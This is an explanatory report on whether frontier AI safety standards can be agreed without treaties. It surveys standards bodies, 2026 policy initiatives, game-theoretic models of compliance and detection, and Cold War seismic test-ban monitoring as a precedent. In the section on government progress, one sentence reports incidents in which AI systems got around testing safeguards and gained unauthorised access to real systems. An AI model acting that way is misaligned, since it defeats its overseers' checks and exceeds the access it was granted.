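# Can technical AI safety standards be agreed without wider political cooperation?

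## What a technical standard is and what "independent of governance" can mean

Technical safety standards for AI specify in writing how developers should build, test, measure or manage AI systems to keep them from causing serious harm. Electrical engineers have had an international standards body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), since 1906, and its members still agree on specifications for products from plugs to wind turbines, even when their governments do not get along. It is an open question whether companies, standards bodies and government testers can do the same for the most capable AI models without a binding agreement between governments.

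No binding international agreement sets safety tests or limits for frontier AI models. Three frontier developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to set up their own standards body, free of government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to a report in The Information relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, warned the prime minister in late November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. The prime minister read the warning to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. If the institute is right, standards that wait for a treaty could arrive too late, which is the main practical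 reason for trying to agree them without one.

### Standards, testing protocols, commitments and regulation

A technical standard is a written specification that others can follow and check. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. It does not limit what a model may be able to do, so a company could meet it in full and still release a dangerous model.

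A testing protocol is an agreed procedure that specifies what testers examine, which tasks and tools they use, and how they score and report the results. Cybench, a benchmark from 2024, gives AI models 40 tasks from hacking competitions, but a model's score also depends on how the test is run. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try. If a tester allows ten independent tries and counts any success, the chance of a recorded success rises to $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Two honest testers could therefore get very different results for the same model and task, so comparing their results is of little use unless they follow a common protocol.

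A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty behind it. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, made one on 9 November 2026 when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories did not settle who judges what is appropriate, so the companies will probably make much of that judgement themselves.

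Regulation is law backed by penalties. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine companies that do not.

The boundaries between these are blurred. Standards do not bind anyone by themselves (Kerry 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*), but governments can write them into law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a mixed case because it is a voluntary document on how to meet legal duties. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the Code, but considers it highly contested and exposed to geopolitical pressure.

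### Who writes standards and how they vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. By Kerry's count, it had issued 17 standards and reports by March 2024 and had 27 more in progress. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote.

Delegates first look for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group. The draft then goes to a ballot. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' common rulebook, it passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. The limit on votes against is usually the stricter test, and it lets a modest bloc of countries block a draft, though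 no single government can. If 30 participating countries vote yes or no, for example, eight votes against are enough to reject it.

Government involvement in each country's vote varies widely. The American member is a private non-profit, the American National Standards Institute, and industry does most of the work. In China, a state agency leads and organises companies to do the drafting. Kerry is not very worried about this. Participants told him that Chinese delegates had often been constructive, and that attempts to manipulate the process had mostly failed because the committees rejected weak proposals. These participants are insiders, however, and much of the experience they describe comes from fields such as telecommunications. AI standards also involve broader social questions than a specification for a machine part does, and it is less obvious that technical soundness can settle those.

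Several other organisations matter for AI:

- CEN and CENELEC write European standards. They often adopt ISO and IEC texts, sometimes with changes, and they also write harmonised standards at the Commission's request.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that mostly convenes and advises. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models and works with developers on voluntary standards.
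- Industry consortia are groups of companies that write specifications or share practices among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. A consortium can move faster than ISO because fewer parties have to agree, but outsiders have no vote in it.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who say that standards can be independent of governance may mean quite different things.

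The weakest claim is that parties can agree a standard without a treaty on the subject. This is true, since SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001 without an AI treaty. But ISO and IEC still get help from a trade treaty. Kerry notes that the World Trade Organization recognises differing national standards as potential trade barriers and encourages countries to adopt international ones. It is hard to say how well ISO and IEC standards would spread without that treaty.

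A stronger claim is that parties can agree a standard without any government's backing. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be an example. ISO and IEC are not examples, because some of their national members are government bodies. The Paris Declaration is not one either, because nine heads of state and government signed it.

Independence can also mean agreement between firms or experts of rival states, which for frontier AI are mainly the United States and China. This matters most if the worry is a race, because a developer that accepts a burdensome safeguard will want to know that its foreign competitors accept it too. Both countries are members of SC 42. The three companies planning their own body are all American, so they could work without any government and still have no agreement with anyone in China. The Paris Declaration falls somewhere in between. American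 companies signed it although their government did not, which is a kind of independence, but it has no Chinese signatory, public or private.

### Writing, adopting and checking

After experts write a standard, developers or governments have to adopt it, and someone other than the developer has to check that the developer does what it requires (verification). An arrangement can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Experts have finished ISO/IEC 42001, companies can adopt it voluntarily, and auditors can certify those that do. But the auditors check management procedures, so a certificate is weak evidence about what a particular model can do.

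Checking the models themselves is harder. Chatham House argues that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, and rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Britain founded its institute in 2023 with £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major labs spend in a week. The latest British budget adds £500 million, but this must also cover AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

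Even when an evaluator has access, the public may not learn what it finds. At the November committee hearing, Byrne, a member of parliament, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons to redact, such as security, but if it controls what its evaluator may publish, it still controls part of the checking.

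The steps also help locate the political obstacles. Chatham House gives a reason for each of the two leading powers to refuse an enforceable agreement. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international deal when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training processes. The first reason is an obstacle to binding adoption and the second to checking, but neither stops American and Chinese experts from writing a test together.

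This may be too optimistic about the writing step. Chatham House also thinks that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, including what counts as credible evidence of risk, and that disagreement will make it hard to agree on a test. But a common testing protocol is one of the few ways to produce evidence that both sides might accept, so it could come before political agreement and make that agreement easier. Past cases are the best guide to which effect is stronger. Each of the nine case studies that follow covers what the parties agreed, which political support was missing, what made the parties comply, and where the arrangement broke or might break.

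### How far governments have got

On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. They called on companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The statement is not binding, and it asks UN members only to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at launch, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026) noted that the United States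 and China were missing. Those two countries have a separate dialogue with each other.

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members, who assess the evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose rules on states. According to Chatham House, the UN's habit of deciding by consensus also tends to weaken texts to what the least willing member will accept.

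Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, for 2027, and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles on 30 November 2026:

- Humans keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
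- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the labs and called the four principles the start of a conversation, according to Byrne's transcript. The technical work is to begin before the diplomacy is finished. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where the presidency passes to Britain. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board for the compact to work.

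Rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026). The autumn's events only partly fit that view. The leaders who signed the September statement cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, so incidents well short of a catastrophe did move some governments, but the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). If the three developers keep to their schedule, their own standards body will have been running for most of a year by then.

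## Which standards hold without enforcement and which do not

*Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) traces the need for enforcement to the parties' incentives. In a coordination problem, each party does best by matching the others, so an agreement holds without enforcement. For example, a railway company that picks a different track gauge from its neighbours mainly hurts itself, because it cannot run trains onto their lines. In a cooperation problem (Stein's word is "collaboration"), everyone gains if all comply, but each gains more by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. In arms control, for instance, a state that cheats in secret may come out ahead. Such agreements need monitoring and enforcement.

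Stein wrote about states, but the logic also applies to companies. The tables below show illustrative payoffs for two imaginary AI developers, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

### Choosing a common format

Suppose A and B want to learn from each other's safety incidents, and either of two report formats would work. If they use the same one, each can easily read and compare the other's reports.

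| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses format 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to use format 1, A should use it too. Once both use it, a developer that switches alone reduces its payoff from 3 to 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. The developers need no inspectors or penalties. They only need to expect each other to use the same format, and a published standard is a good way to create that expectation.

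The language standard in air traffic control holds without enforcement because nobody gains by being unable to talk to the tower, according to Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the 1982 article. Pilots who fly between countries must know enough English to talk to controllers, though a pilot and a controller can use any other language they share.

In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) link some standards to network effects, where each new user makes a standard more useful to existing users. They contrast these with problems such as pollution, where one party gains and others are harmed, and argue that the two need different mixes of private and public rule-making.

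### When each side prefers its own format

Companies are seldom indifferent between formats. Each may have built software and trained staff around its own, which makes switching a nuisance.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's format** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both matching outcomes are still stable. If B adopts A's format it gets only 2, but going back to its own format alone would leave it with 1. The difficulty is in bargaining beforehand over whose format to use. In a standoff, B gets 1 point less per round than if it gave in, but if A then yields, B gains 2 points in every later round. So both parties may rationally hold out for a while. Stein observes that this kind of defection is public, since its purpose is to make the other side move. That makes it easier to deal with than secret cheating, but it can still delay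 a standard a lot.

Stein describes two kinds of rule that settle such disputes. One favours a particular party, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". The other depends on the situation. For example, if the car on the right goes first, every driver gets a fair share of the right of way over many crossings. Taking turns is not very practical for report formats, because the developers would have to keep switching formats. They could trade instead, so that A's incident format and B's test format both become standard.

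Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that power decides disputes over which of several efficient deals to choose, when each is better for some states and worse for others. Disputes in international communications were mostly of this kind, rather than failures to notice deals that would have benefited everyone. States created no common regime for radio broadcasting or satellite imaging, where power was lopsided and they also disagreed on principles. They did create one for radio frequencies, where no state could settle the matter alone, and its rules changed as power shifted.

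Drezner (2007), writing for Cato Unbound about the book *All Politics Is Global*, went further and claimed that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Drezner measured power by market size, so the great powers at the time were the United States and the European Union. Both saw large benefits and low costs in coordinating the technical side of the internet, and left much of it to private bodies. They could not agree on genetically modified crops, because farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups on each side had too much at stake in the existing rules. Two rival standards emerged, and the rest of the world split between them. The table allows for this outcome too, because B does better to keep its own format if switching lowers its payoff by more than 1 further point.

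Governments that disagree can also settle for what Drezner calls "sham standards". Bach (2007), reviewing *All Politics Is Global*, describes these as vague, unenforceable texts that may satisfy political constituencies but regulate nothing. The Paris Declaration's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is arguably close to this.

Florini (2007), replying to Drezner, called his argument badly overstated, and Bach points out that the theory rests on a few cases and twenty or thirty years of evidence. If the theory is right, though, agreement becomes less likely as the number of great powers grows, so AI standards that need China as well as the United States and Europe would be harder to agree.

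Büthe and Mattli (2011), in *The New Global Rulers*, give economic power a smaller role. They studied private international rule-makers and found that a country's influence depended on whether its standards bodies could supply information in time and present a single position. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), many fields have one uncontested private rule-making organisation, so its standard becomes the global rule.

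These findings may be compatible with Drezner's. When everyone accepts one forum, skill within it matters a lot, but a great power that dislikes the forum can go elsewhere. Drezner says the United States and the EU did this when they set up ICANN, the private body that manages internet names, rather than leave the job to the UN's telecommunications agency. Frontier AI has no uncontested forum yet. The ISO/IEC subcommittee, the American standards institute, the Frontier Model Forum and the body that three developers are planning could all claim the role, so the parties may have to negotiate which forum to use before they can work on the standard itself.

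### Holding back a release

Now suppose A and B each have a new model and have promised not to release it until it passes a safety test. If both wait, they are less likely to cause an accident that damages the whole industry, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains by releasing whatever B does. If B holds, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B releases, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Publishing the promise as a standard does not by itself change the payoffs in the table.

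Stein argues that agreements of this type must define cheating explicitly, make it observable and set verification procedures. The US-Soviet arms limitation agreements had such provisions, as did the International Coffee Agreement, through which countries divided up the coffee market.

Much depends on whether these payoffs are right. Suppose each developer fears an accident so much that releasing alone is worth only 2 to it. Each would then prefer to hold if the other holds. If A thinks B will hold with probability $p$, holding is worth $3p$ and releasing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so A should hold if $p$ is at least one half. Stein calls this an assurance game and gives the example of extradition treaties, which mainly reassure each state about what the other will do. Developers with these preferences would need some evidence about each other, but much less enforcement.

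Rivalry can make things worse than the table suggests. If A and B care only about their lead over each other, the lead is zero whether both hold or both release, so an agreement to hold gains them nothing. Each also keeps its own format, because adopting the other's would give the other a lead of 2. Stein argues more generally that parties trying to maximise their margin over others have no common interests. This is one reason to look for technical areas where rivals could cooperate without much effect on the balance between them.

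### How likely detection has to be

Developers release models again and again, so a developer that cheats may lose later what it gains today. Suppose A and B play the release game every round, and both hold until one catches the other cheating. After that, they both release and each get 1 point per round forever. A developer that cheats keeps cheating until the other catches it, which happens with probability $q$ in each round. The discount factor $d$, between 0 and 1, is the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now.

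A developer that complies for ever gets 3 in every round, which is worth

$$3 + 3d + 3d^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-d}.$$

Call the value of cheating $V$. The cheat gets 4 in the current round. With probability $q$ the agreement then collapses, and the future from the next round on is worth $1/(1-d)$. Otherwise the cheat is back where it started, with a prospect worth $V$. So

$$V = 4 + d\left[\frac{q}{1-d} + (1-q)V\right], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{4 + \dfrac{dq}{1-d}}{1-d+dq}.$$

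Compliance pays if $3/(1-d) \geq V$. Multiplying both sides by $(1-d)(1-d+dq)$ gives

$$3(1-d) + 3dq \;\geq\; 4(1-d) + dq,$$

which simplifies to

$$q \;\geq\; \frac{1-d}{2d}.$$

| Discount factor $d$ | Lowest $q$ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 |

A patient developer will comply even if the other developer would catch a violation only one time in eight, while an impatient one must expect to be caught three times in four. If $d$ is below one third, the required probability of detection is above 1, so a developer would not comply even if detection were certain.

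Stein would not call this arrangement self-enforcing. Stein's 1982 article uses that term only for cases where defecting itself immediately harms the defector, as with mismatched formats. Here the harm comes later, and only if the other party notices and responds.

Some of the model's simplifications also make compliance look easier to sustain. It has no false alarms, whereas real developers might accuse each other wrongly. It assumes that a developer that is cheated will carry out its threat, even though both would gain by resuming cooperation. And even when $q$ is high enough, the developers could still get stuck in the outcome where both release from the start. The formula gives the minimum level of detection that makes compliance worthwhile, but does not predict that anyone will comply.

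### What changes the numbers in AI

Compliance would be much harder if developers believed that the first company to reach some level of AI wins everything. That belief lowers $d$, because later rounds do not matter once the race is over. Suppose a developer would normally have a $d$ of 0.9, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the race will end before the next round. Its effective $d$ is 0.45, and the detection probability needed to keep it compliant rises from about 6% to about 61%.

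The same belief also increases the gain from cheating. If the payoff from releasing alone is 10 instead of 4, the condition becomes $q \geq 7(1-d)/(2d)$. A developer with a $d$ of 0.8 then needs a detection probability of 87.5% rather than 12.5%, and at a $d$ of 0.5 even certain detection is not enough.

Stein doubted for similar reasons that repetition alone would produce cooperation. Such cooperation requires the interaction to continue indefinitely, but states can disappear and worry about their survival. The stakes are also usually so high that states defect for fear of exploitation unless they have a formal agreement. A company that may run out of money before its next model is probably in a similar position.

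More frequent checks help, because $d$ applies to the gap between rounds. A developer with a yearly $d$ of 0.5 needs a 50% chance of detection if the other checks once a year. With quarterly checks, its $d$ per round is about 0.84, and each check needs only about a 9.5% chance of success. The chance of detection over the year is then roughly 33%, so faster detection can be less reliable and still be sufficient.

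The value of $q$ depends on what outsiders can find out. Everyone can see a public release, but outsiders may not know whether the model passed its test, and they may know nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. Access for independent testers, duties to report incidents and protection for staff who speak up should all raise $q$. Letting a company redact its evaluator's findings lowers it.

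However, the developers who are easiest to keep honest may also be the most stubborn about whose standard to adopt, because patience makes holding out more worthwhile. In the game with rival formats, a developer that holds out for one round loses 1 point and, if the other then yields, gains 2 points in every later round. Holding out is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least $(1-d)/(2d)$, the same expression as before. With a $d$ of 0.8, a 12.5% chance is enough.

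### The case for starting with standards

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that international standards could help coordinate AI development globally. Cihon drew on Abbott and Snidal to distinguish "network standards", which firms keep because they benefit from matching others, from "enforced standards", which need outside pressure. Cihon classed a planned benchmark for facial recognition accuracy as a network standard and a planned standard on making AI systems fail safely as an enforced one.

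Cihon mainly hopes that standards can build trust between competitors. A lab that publicly commits to a specific standard tells others something about how it works without publishing its models. Standards bodies also give experts from rival countries a place to settle technical disagreements. An agreement on definitions or measurements can prepare the ground for a stricter one. Cihon cites nuclear test bans and the protection of the ozone layer. In the ozone case, a framework convention came before the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced. For AI, Cihon proposes a standard way to measure what systems can do, which governments could use in later agreements. Cihon also suggests a safety checklist for researchers, which could develop into certification backed by real-time monitoring of large computing hardware.

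Enforced standards can spread without a treaty requiring them. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Firms paid partly to improve their reputation with regulators. Large customers, insurers, government buyers and campaigners can apply similar pressure. Verdier (2011) gives the example of the groups that campaigned against De Beers and the diamond industry.

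Cihon admits that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems, and adopting an environmental management system is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI. Market pressure is also weaker on basic research, because customers can insist on certified products but do not buy basic research. Cihon therefore thinks a safety standard for research is unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community. World Trade Organization rules do not fill this gap, because they cover only products and related processes, and they let governments depart from international standards for urgent national security reasons.

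A common objection is that standards can only codify agreement that already exists. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung favour AI safety standards, but their account of how American standards usually develop gives this objection some support. Safety experts in industry first converge on good practices through informal networks. Standards bodies then turn some of these practices into standards, lawmakers may refer to them, and organisations such as ISO try to harmonise them across countries. A commenter on their post, evidently Cihon (the comment mentions "my initial report"), concedes that standards have difficulty influencing the leading firms. They are better at spreading those firms' practices to everyone else. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, since the leading firms' work is probably the most dangerous.

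The objection is strong for any standard that requires developers to give something up, but weaker for measurement standards, because a common test may produce evidence that both sides accept.

### Two problems in one standard

A safety standard often involves both a coordination problem and a cooperation problem. Suppose a standard sets a test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and bars developers from releasing a model that fails. Agreeing on the test is mostly a coordination problem, because comparable results are useful to everyone. Withholding a model that fails is a cooperation problem, because its developer loses money while competitors carry on.

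| AI standard | Closest game | What would keep it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, incident-report formats | Common format | A developer that leaves mainly hurts itself |
| Choice of capability test, risk scale or standards body | Rival formats | The same, once the parties have settled on one |
| Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Somewhere in between | Customers and public buyers who ask for certificates |
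| Holding back a model that fails, costly security measures, proposals to limit training | Held release | Likely detection, and a response that outweighs the gain |

Coordinating on a common test can help developers cooperate, because rivals cannot easily tell whether a release broke the promise if each developer uses its own test. Suppose rivals catch 30% of breaches when tests differ, and 60% when there is a common test with published results. Developers with a $d$ of 0.5, who need a 50% detection rate to comply, would then comply instead of cheating. Developers with a $d$ of 0.4, who need 75%, would still cheat. Standards can therefore sometimes create agreement, despite the objection that they cannot, but only among developers who are already fairly close to complying.

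The consequences of failing a test can also influence which test is chosen. A developer that expects its next model to fail a strict test has a reason to argue for a softer one, and it can present this as a technical disagreement. Choosing a test is then no longer a simple coordination problem, because everyone involved knows what the result will later require. Experts may agree more easily on a test that has no consequences attached yet, but such a test does not hold back any release.

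Competition law also complicates such agreements, because competitors who jointly hold back products can look much like a cartel. Stein notes that society usually prefers oligopolists to compete. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law gives genuine standard-setting special antitrust protection, which makes it a less risky way for labs to work together on safety. That protection fits a shared test fairly well, but it is less clear that it would cover a promise to delay a release.

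## Monitoring nuclear tests: scientists build a shared protocol while treaty talks stall

From 1976 to 1996, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear explosions. The system was meant to verify compliance with a test ban that governments had not agreed and, for most of those years, were not negotiating. This is a useful precedent for AI because experts from rival states wrote and rehearsed a monitoring protocol before there was a treaty.

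### The 1958 conference

An earlier attempt had gone badly. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, held a Conference of Experts in Geneva on how to verify a test ban. They thought explosions in the air or the sea would be fairly easy to detect. A deep underground explosion was harder to detect because no radioactive debris would reach the surface and only seismic waves could reveal it. They proposed about 180 "control posts" around the world and, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, recommended specifications for the posts' equipment.

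According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the experts expected such a network to identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of chemical explosive). Inspectors would have to check the rest on the ground. The Soviet side estimated 20 of these unexplained events a year and the American side estimated 100, so they had agreed on a network but not on how many inspections it would require.

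Within months, the United States had new data from its own underground tests that cast doubt on the network. An American panel met in January 1959 to look for ways to improve it without adding manned posts, according to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. Nobody built the network. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans but not underground tests, and Richards and Zavales attribute this partly to a general perception that seismic monitoring was inadequate. That perception may have been too pessimistic. Judging by later networks, Console thinks the 1958 design could have monitored the globe down to magnitude 3 rather than 4, and so detected ground motion ten times weaker.

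Timing was probably one problem in 1958. Treaty talks opened that October, so any change in the technical estimates also changed how many foreign inspectors a government might have to admit. The later group could revise its numbers more freely.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. For the same strength of P wave (the fast pressure wave that arrives first), an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves. Depth also helps tell them apart, because nobody can set off a bomb 50 kilometres down. But analysts need several stations to estimate an event's location and depth, and they can only compare wave strengths if they know how each instrument responds.

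In the 1950s, seismologists often could not compare records from different stations. The stations used seismographs with different frequency ranges, which hampered the test ban talks, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*. Stations also have to keep consistent time. P waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres per second, so a one-second error in an arrival time is equivalent to about 8 kilometres of distance.

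*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, gives an example of how much the frequency range matters. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre. In September 1979 its instruments recorded a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in the Soviet Far East and, a minute later, a Soviet nuclear test of less than one kiloton in Kazakhstan. The earthquake dominates the record in the usual band of 1.2 to 3.2 hertz (cycles per second), but the explosion is obvious between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. A state that tried to hide a test behind an earthquake would therefore run a serious risk of getting caught, but only if the stations recorded the higher frequencies.

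Geology can also make a state appear to be violating a treaty when it is complying. For years, some Americans suspected that Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The two explosions had similar yields, but NORSAR's instruments measured the American one at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in ground motion, so the Soviet signal was about 63 times as strong ($10^{1.8}$), mainly because the rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much more of the energy. NORSAR had also developed a better way to estimate yields, using a different type of wave, and the controversy died down.

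### A mandate without a treaty

After an expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, were convinced that occasional meetings would achieve little. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created it on 22 July 1976. Experts from 27 countries took part in at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon joined, and China was taking part by 1986.

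The group's mandate was limited to specifying a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data. Governments limited the work to seismology for political reasons, according to *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013). Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, writes that nobody saw its work as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to begin them. This probably made it easier to join, since a government could send experts without conceding anything about its own weapons. Even the idea of international monitoring was contentious. Bulgaria, a Soviet ally, had argued at the United Nations that national seismic stations were sufficient.

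The group had a basic design by March 1978. More than 50 stations would send data to international centres over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and strength ("Level I" data). It would send the full recording, or waveform, only on request ("Level II" data).

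This was partly because communication links were too slow. Console puts the telex links of the 1970s at 80 bits per second, while one sensor taking 20 readings a second at 16 bits each produces 320 bits per second. The Soviet Union and its allies also preferred to move in small steps, and the method of exchanging waveforms remained contentious until the mid-1980s.

### Three rehearsals

The group ran many small trials and three large ones.

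| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| **Countries** | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| **Stations** | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end |
| **Data** | Basic measurements | Measurements and sections of waveform | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |
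| **Data centres** | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |

The events in the first test were mainly natural earthquakes, so countries could practise together without revealing much about their weapons. The test showed that the exchange could work, but also that the equipment needed to be improved and better standardised.

Political change in the Soviet Union then led to changes in the protocol. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed much wider use of digital waveforms. Soviet experts began attending technical workshops outside Geneva after many years of absence, and several visited NORSAR in 1987. The group published a revised design in 1989.

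In the second test, the four centres analysed waveforms as well as basic measurements, and took turns merging their results into a single list of events. The group concluded from this that the final system should have only one centre. The software also had to be replaced, because it was not good enough at working out which signals at different stations came from the same event. This is hard because if ten stations each record five signals in the same period, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, ways to choose one from each.

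The older method started from a trial location and searched through combinations of signals. NORSAR had developed an alternative in 1989 that starts with a grid of points covering the area of interest. For each point, the computer calculates when waves from an event there would reach each station, adds up the signals that arrived at about those times, and declares an event if the total is high enough. For the third test, American contractors extended this method to the whole globe.

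The third test was a rehearsal of the complete system. Primary stations sent data continuously to the centre in Arlington, and auxiliary stations helped refine the locations of events the primary network had found. The centre had about 50 full-time staff, and the United States paid its estimated cost of $30 million a year. Console counts 99,212 events in the centre's reviewed bulletins, or more than 50 a day.

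### What the negotiators used

Treaty negotiations began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing. These changes explain the start of the talks much better than the seismologists' work does, but that work gave the negotiators a head start. They based the list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on those in the third test, and made only slight changes to the group's proposal for 120 auxiliary stations. The United States later donated the Arlington centre's software to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

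Countries had shared little experience of three other monitoring methods: detecting radioactive particles, underwater sound and infrasound (sound too low for people to hear). The negotiators' experts first had to establish what these methods could do, but they still agreed on networks for all three. The negotiators left out satellites, partly because of the cost and partly because few countries had shared what they knew. Countries evidently didn't have to rehearse a method together before agreeing to use it, but rehearsing saved a lot of work.

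Ringdal and colleagues and Dahlman and Console credit the group with much of this success. They all belonged to it, so they may overrate its influence, but the overlap between the group's third test and the treaty's network is fairly concrete evidence that the group had influence.

The group's protocol could not resolve the hardest questions, which were political. Governments did not want the data centre to decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test, so the centre supplies data and each state judges for itself. An on-site inspection needs 30 votes from a 51-member council. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. India objected to this rule and to the lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and refused to host any of the monitoring stations.

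The Geneva conference required consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). Supporters instead took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September.

### A working network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has 188 signatories. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

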